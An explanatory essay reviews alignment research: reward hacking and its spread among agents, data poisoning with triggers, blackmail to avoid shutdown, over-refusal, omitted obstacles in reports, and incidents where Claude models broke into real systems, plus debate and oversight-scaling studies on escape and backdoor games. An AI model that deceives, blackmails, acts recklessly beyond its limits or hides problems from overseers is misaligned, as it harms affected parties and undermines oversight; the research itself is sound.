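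Inoculation has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues used it on a data set that had taught GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in a certain format. Most of the inoculated versions almost never did so, but the rate approached 100% when the researchers gave them the inoculation instruction again. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could set off the behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers came closer to Anthropic's conditions by training GPT-4.1 on its own outputs. The original instruction then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, about half the rate after training on another model's outputs, and similar instructions no longer produced any. That is encouraging for Anthropic's method, although the same change did not help another model, Qwen3-32B.

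How far the cheating spreads seems to depend on the training. Wang and colleagues found that training on reward hacks from real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but didn't cause broad misalignment. A more recent experiment produced worse behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simulation with a task that it couldn't complete honestly. The model attacked an outside company's simulated systems in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. A flaw in the feedback on one task can therefore affect behaviour on tasks where the feedback was fine.

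### Poisoned data

Outsiders can exploit the same tendency to behave differently on cue. The Second Key Update cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a triggered behaviour, whatever the model's size.

If the effect of poisoned documents depends on their number and not their share of the training data, adding another trillion clean words offers little protection. Ordinary safety training may not help much either, since its examples are unlikely to contain a trigger that the developers don't know about. When the trigger is absent, the poisoned model gives good answers, earns good ratings and passes its tests, just as the CoinRun agent collected every coin while the coins were in their usual place. Developers therefore have to check where their data comes from before training, because they can't count on later stages to remove the effects of poisoned data.

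### What the 2026 incidents suggest about training

AI agents encounter unfamiliar situations more often than chatbots do, because each action changes what they face next. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases where Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

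The models responded in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model examined whether the internet was real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped its attack when it realised its mistake.
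- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after trying to abort its task.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the cases in July as closer to operational failures. By September, the company had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

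Anthropic found no single cause in the training, but one of its hypotheses closely resembles the coin experiment. Many training environments are simulations, so a model is usually right when it concludes during training that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, mostly in faulty computer tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. The excuse became less common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded it. But the model may still have learned to assume it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure, and that assumption was false on the real internet.

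Better evidence comes from a few training environments that Anthropic left out of the released version of Mythos 5. In these environments, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of the model with them and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through its training and continued training it with a wider range of such environments. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The released model scored about 4.1. The comparison used only 12 scenarios and an AI grader, but it is more informative than comparing different products because both models started from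 the same copy.

The incidents were rare, and Anthropic found no others as serious when it searched roughly 481 million transcripts. They were also unusual, since someone had asked the models to carry out an attack and the company had switched off the safeguards that normally accompany its products. Anthropic did most of this analysis itself, though it has given the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation. Still, unlike an experiment with a coin, these cases show that well-trained commercial models can cause real harm.

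### Agents that learn from each other's cheating

Other agents can also change the situation an agent faces. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

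In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' work, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table shows how much teammates' cheating affected the agents' own.

| Comparison | Cheated after exposure | Cheated without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat, or only honest work | 94% | 4% |
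| The same agent on a new problem, with an empty record | 70% | 32% |
| A fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |
| Had a cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents, or had none | 44% | 2% |

Rejecting cheats prevented less further cheating than one might hope. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked better than rejection, at least when the system had not already accepted the cheat.

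The models' weights did not change during the experiments, so the results don't come from new training. The experiments show that training had taught most of these models to follow the rule only under some conditions, which a single sentence could change. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given that sentence. Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of failure, and that developers should also test them when they can see other agents' graded work.

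The results don't mean that every team of agents will start cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks this may partly reflect differences in alignment training. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw.

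Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. In 2026, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency to cheat rather than created it.

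### Can developers teach the right lesson?

The most direct response is to vary the training. That worked in the coin example, and Anthropic's impossible tasks seem to have worked against biased reasoning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes another case at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mainly attribute this to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, while the dilemmas involved an agent with tools. When they added descriptions of tools to the training chats, behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

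Variety has a limit, because developers can't include every situation. If they train on the situations they test, good results can also mislead them about how the model behaves elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, it did better on the test but not on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than later models.

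Explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better than only demonstrating it. The table gives average rates of misbehaviour in dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | About 3% |
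| The same with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |

The AI made the right choice in every example, so the correctness of the behaviour can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. An AI could draw many lessons from a reply that only carries out the work, including "do the assigned task", but far fewer from one that explains why blackmail is wrong.

The researchers got about the same result as in the last row with less than 1/28 of the data, using conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives advice. This is stronger evidence that good behaviour carries over, because giving advice in a chat is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone. The result depended on the quality of the advice, and the rate went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised its replies to fit Anthropic's written principles.

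Good behaviour can therefore spread in much the same way as bad behaviour. Since training on bad car advice can give a model a bad character, it makes sense that training on stories about good characters can do the opposite. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs. None of this material was about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

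Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They tested mostly small and medium-sized Claude models on a few kinds of dilemma. Anthropic has used the methods for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests. Opus 4.7, a later model, still attacked a company that it had identified as real. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

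## Will these methods still work on more capable models?

Most training methods depend on people noticing a model's mistakes. Raters have to recognise bad answers, and testers have to find the prompts that make the model fail. Both jobs become harder when the model has more knowledge than the people checking it, so training that works on today's models could fail on later ones even if developers apply it just as carefully.

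The International AI Safety Report has never given a firm answer to this problem. The 2024 edition said it was unclear whether and how people could oversee AI that surpasses them, and called the published research highly preliminary. By January 2025 a few experiments had gone well, and the 2025 edition said they might one day give developers a practical way to check whether training rewards the right behaviour. In discussing how people could lose control of AI, the 2026 edition says it "remains unclear" whether existing research will be enough as systems become more capable. It also cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback by finding unwanted behaviour that training mistakenly rewards.

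### Do more capable systems exploit feedback more?

The 2026 Report cites three studies for that last claim. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested it most directly. They wrote nine flawed reward functions across four simulations, trained agents on the flawed rewards, then scored the same agents on the true ones. They varied capability mainly by making the agents' neural networks larger, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

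| Simulation | Flawed rewards tried | True reward fell as agents became more capable | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A city's response to COVID-19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the reward measured the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 60 miles an hour when another needs to join. If they all slow to 50 to let it in, the average speed is 50. If the new car waits on the slip road forever, the average is about 57. Small networks merged, but large ones learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road.

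The switch came abruptly at a certain size, so a developer who had watched only smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such changes automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector they tested performed close to chance on at least one task.

Some of these failures are more convincing than others. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks protected the patient's health better. They failed only because the researchers had defined the true goal as low cost for a patient who struggles to pay. In the COVID simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both infections and average restrictions low, but the true reward also counted political cost. The parked car is a clearer failure, but it was unusually easy to produce because average speed and short journeys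 conflicted. In most of the other cases, the two rewards were positively correlated, yet the true reward could still fall.

The second study is the early work by Perez and colleagues on sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) repeated their tests on Google's PaLM models, using questions of opinion that have no correct answer. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% when the model grew from 8 billion to 62 billion weights, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. The researchers saw no obvious reason for this. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions increased sycophancy at every size. Fairly simple training data reduced it, though, so a tendency that grows with size need not be hard to correct.

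The third study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, provides weaker support because it tested whether one kind of cheating leads to worse kinds, not whether stronger models cheat more.

The claim rests mostly on small networks in simulations and on language models that are now several generations old, so "early evidence" is a fair description. The studies do show that a reward can be good enough for a weak system but not for a strong one, and a developer who tests only the weak system won't find that out.

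### Helping people check work they can't judge alone

One response is to make the supervisors more capable too. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI, in the hope that supervision will improve as the models do.

Written critiques are the simplest version. For example, one model writes a program, and another model, or a second copy of the same one, reports that the program crashes when the input is an empty list. A person who would not have found the bug can confirm it by running the program on an empty list. This method relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. If the critique is hard to judge, a model can criticise the critique, and so on.

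Another approach splits a hard question into easier ones. A rater who can't say whether the elderly patient should take warfarin may be able to check separate answers about her risk of stroke, her risk of bleeding and how her kidneys affect the dose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, which uses the combined answers to the easier questions as the training signal for the hard one. The weak point is the splitting, because the combined answer will leave out anything that nobody thought to ask about.

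In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model labels data without help, and developers train a stronger model on those labels. This stands in for people training a model more capable than themselves. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the aim as drawing out strong capabilities under weak supervision. If the weak model labels 80% of examples correctly and its mistakes are random, the strong model can't predict the mistakes. The only pattern it can learn is the correct one, so it may end up more accurate than the weak model. But if the weak model errs because it labels anything that sounds confident as correct, its mistakes follow a pattern that a strong model can readily learn. The evaluators misled by RLHF-trained models made this second kind of mistake.

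Testing any of these methods requires a task that the supervisor can't reliably judge but that someone else knows the answer to. In one design, called sandwiching, non-experts get help from a model that is better than they are at the task but worse than experts, and researchers measure whether the non-experts can then match the experts. Most experiments on debate have used another design, which withholds information from the supervisor.

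### Does debate help the judge?

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each copy can help its case by exposing the other's mistakes. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, as the researchers hoped, honesty is the best strategy for both copies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Over three rounds, debaters who could read the story argued and quoted from it to a judge who couldn't, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with one-sided advice, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. That model argued for the wrong answer half the time. Each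 question had two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No help | One-sided advice | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the stories scored about 89% in earlier research, so debate brought the human judges close to that level. The model judges remained well below the 92.5% they scored when given the full text.

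The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judgments became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. Debate improved accuracy because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. This result is promising because it suggests that the danger of persuasive AI lies partly in hearing only one side.

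It's less clear that this applies to other subjects. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, with language models as the judges. Debate beat one-sided advice on all nine, but this is a weak comparison, because a judge who believes an adviser assigned a random side will be right half the time. A better comparison is with a judge who answers without help. Debate clearly beat that only on the reading tasks, where the judge couldn't see the text. On the others, including mathematics, it gave a small advantage or none. Even on the reading tasks, a judge who could read the article did at least as well as one who relied on debate.

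The likely reason is that the reading tasks test access to information more than ability. The debaters have the story and the judge doesn't, so a verified quotation immediately gives the judge the missing information. In a mathematics problem, the judge can already see everything and may still be unable to follow it. Superhuman AI would create gaps in both information and ability, and the gap in ability looks harder to close with a quotation.

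Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use them. Judges believed a lone adviser about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the adviser's mistakes. With an opponent present, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones, which is probably a good tradeoff for training.

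### Training models to debate

The 2025 Report cited two studies as showing that optimising models to debate made them easier to supervise, but Kenton and colleagues used finished models and did not train them to debate. The training result comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024).

A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights debated copies of itself, again on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, the debate continued from both, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo rated its confidence in each side at the end. Training then used a modified form of DPO to favour whichever speech led to higher confidence in the speaker's side. Nobody told the model or the judge which answers were right during training, which matters because there may be no answer key for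 superhuman work.

After the debaters were trained, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a one-sided adviser in the same way didn't improve the judge's accuracy. The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the advisers quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' arguments also convinced a judge they had never trained against, but part of what the advisers learned seems to have been specific to one judge.

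A further comparison casts doubt on the usual explanation of why debate works.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An argument for one side | 68% |
| Arguments for each side, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both arguments together, written independently | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

Most of the benefit comes from the judge hearing both sides. Letting the debaters answer each other adds at most 2 points, and even that may come from how the researchers trained the debaters. Debates without replies did just as well. Yet the theory relied on refutation to help a weak judge follow a strong debater's arguments on difficult questions.

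The gain of 4 points is real but small, and it comes from one task and one small model. Earlier attempts to train debaters found no significant improvement, and several experiments with human debaters also failed. A more capable model might also find ways to confuse the judge. For example, it could build an argument of a hundred steps with one subtle flaw, which an honest opponent might be unable to find even while knowing that the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Theorists have since proved that some forms of debate withstand such arguments under certain conditions, but these proofs assume that the debaters have learned to play as well as possible.

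### How far ahead can the stronger model be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated it as a contest between an overseer and a model trying to escape oversight, and gave each player a rating like those of chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

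An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Each model has separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, because it may be better at catching tricks than at playing them. The researchers then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

They tested four games. In Debate, the judge is the overseer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and the other looks for it. Mafia is the party game about finding a secret killer, and Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its company.

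A developer might also oversee a much stronger model in stages. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The following invented example uses the paper's formulas. The target model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point in the game, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability.

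| Stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two stages are best here. Adding more makes each step safer but creates more chances to fail. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, staging would only lower the chance of success, from 9% with one stage to about 6% with two.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings they had measured to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger, using the best number of stages. Debate did best at 51.7%, followed by Mafia at 13.5%, Backdoor Code at 10.0% and Wargames at 9.4%. The rates were lower against still stronger models.

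The figure for Debate greatly overstates how much oversight helped, because random guessing is right 50% of the time and oversight added less than 2 points to that. In the other games, random play almost never wins, so their success rates of about 10% are a larger gain over chance.

The paper also treats it as promising that better judges scored higher in Debate while better debaters gained no advantage. But the main version used factual questions from a test called TruthfulQA, which a more capable judge would presumably answer better even without debate. Since Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate on that kind of task, the rising scores may reflect the judges' own ability more than any effect of debate.

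In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models, which makes the findings more reassuring than the headline result suggests. However, all four games are simplified, and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. The estimates also assume that each stage is independent, but one overseer might well miss the same flaw as the last. The estimates are useful mainly as a first attempt to quantify a hope that researchers had mostly described in words.

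### Could a proof replace the judge?

Safe-by-design methods avoid relying on the opinion of a judge less capable than the model by requiring a guarantee instead. A verifier, such as the one that checks the reservoir's gates, only has to confirm that the world model predicts no forbidden outcome, so it doesn't need to be as capable as the system proposing the action. In principle, the guarantee could therefore still hold for a much more capable system.

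Each of the three parts is much harder to build for a general-purpose assistant. The specification for a reservoir is a water level, while one for an assistant would have to define things like honesty and harm. According to the 2025 Report, researchers don't know how to specify such values and may never be able to. They could write the specification in ordinary language, but then something would have to interpret it, probably another language model with weaknesses of its own.

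The world model has to predict what happens after the assistant acts. Water follows known physics, but the effect of a paragraph of advice depends on who reads it, what they already believe and whom they tell. A model that could predict those effects would need to be at least as general as the assistant, and nobody has a way to prove that it is accurate.

The verifier also has to cover every relevant case. Large networks have billions of weights and accept more possible inputs than anyone could list, and the 2026 Report says that current proofs cannot scale to them. Better automatic theorem provers would help with this part but not the first two. Even where the methods work, the resulting systems rarely perform as well as ordinary ones, so companies have little commercial reason to use them.

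Some researchers therefore have more modest aims. One proposal is to build AI that only makes predictions and pursues no goals, and to use it as an independent check on agents that do. *Calibrating Conservatism* adapts statistical techniques called conformal methods to AI agents. These use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. The usual guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, and a more capable agent is likely to produce cases that don't. Both proposals would also mostly add safeguards around a model without changing its training.

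### Newer models often behave better

In the companies' own measurements, newer models mostly don't behave worse than older ones. Examples include OpenAI's simulation of coding work and Anthropic's tests of prompt injection and blackmail. If capability made alignment much harder, we would expect each generation to behave worse than the last.

The most recent comparison is more mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions.

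Failing to mention a missing file may seem trivial next to blackmail, but it matters for oversight because someone who delegates a long task depends on the final report to know what went wrong. A model that does fewer bad things but is less forthcoming about its difficulties could be safer in one sense yet harder to supervise.

Anthropic's results have exceptions too. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate requests, and Mythos 5 carried out a break-in during a security test. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes all these measurements less reliable because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in ordinary use.

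This is consistent with the findings of Pan and colleagues, who made agents more capable while keeping the flawed reward the same. By the time companies release a more capable model, they have usually also fixed faulty training tasks, added safety data and rewritten their policies. The improvement across generations therefore shows that developers have so far kept up with whatever extra difficulty capability brings. It doesn't show that the difficulty is small, or that developers would keep up if capability grew faster than their ability to find mistakes.

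### Tasks that take a person more than a day

Capability has grown faster than the 2026 Report expected. The Report concluded that AI could not yet escape human control, partly because agents working on their own lost track of their progress and reliably failed at longer tasks. But it also noted that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the older pace, it would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026. That month, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR now estimates that time horizons double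 about every 3.6 months.

The Report's judgment that long autonomous operation was infeasible is therefore out of date, at least for software. A model that completes a task only half the time is still unreliable, and well-defined tasks with checkable answers are easier than running a business or evading a security team. But readers looking for reassurance on this point will need newer evidence than the 2026 edition.

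Longer tasks also make the training methods harder to apply. A rater can compare two paragraphs in a few minutes, but comparing two attempts at a project that would take an expert more than three working days is much harder. The debate experiments used short stories and three rounds of argument, so they didn't test tasks anywhere near that long. Automatic checks can confirm a definite answer, but they can't detect a reckless shortcut unless somebody thought to check for it.

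### Easier or harder?

Researchers who expect alignment to become easier often point out that many early failures happened because a model misread what people wanted. A more capable model is better at working out what a vague instruction means, applying a written policy to an unusual case and recognising a harmful request in code or in Swahili. On this view, the progress that makes supervision necessary also provides tools for it, because more capable models can help to supervise other models. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave better results, and in experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made the truth easier to find.

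The opposing view is that a model can understand what people want without acting on it. A model that can predict what would really benefit a user can also predict what a hurried rater will approve, and training that rewards approval favors acting on the second prediction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that rewards will become harder to specify as models produce more complex outputs and get better at exploiting mistakes. For instance, a model rewarded for developing popular software might make it addictive or find ways to bias the users' ratings. More careful scrutiny would normally catch some of this, but the paper predicts that scrutiny will become less effective once models know enough about their own situation to tell what their supervisors can see.

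This second argument is stronger if developers must succeed at oversight repeatedly and a single failure is permanent, a case Engels and colleagues consider. If each attempt had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of still being in control would drop below half after seven attempts. At 1%, it would take 69 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the risk never changes, and someone who expects alignment to become easier would reject both assumptions. Estimates of the risk vary widely. The same paper cites Yann LeCun as thinking it negligible, Dario Amodei of Anthropic as putting it at 10% to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton as thinking it high enough to make losing control of superhuman AI the default outcome.

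Much of the disagreement is about whether supervisors will be able to check the work of more capable models. If checking work stays easier than doing it, as in reading comprehension, a modest advantage for the truth may be enough for these methods to keep working, because better models will keep producing better critics. But if some work becomes too complex for any trusted checker, training will reward whatever looks right, and more capable models will produce work that looks better without being better. The 2024 experiments found little benefit from debate on mathematics, but the judges were small models by today's standards, and nobody has shown whether stronger judges would benefit more from debate or need it less.
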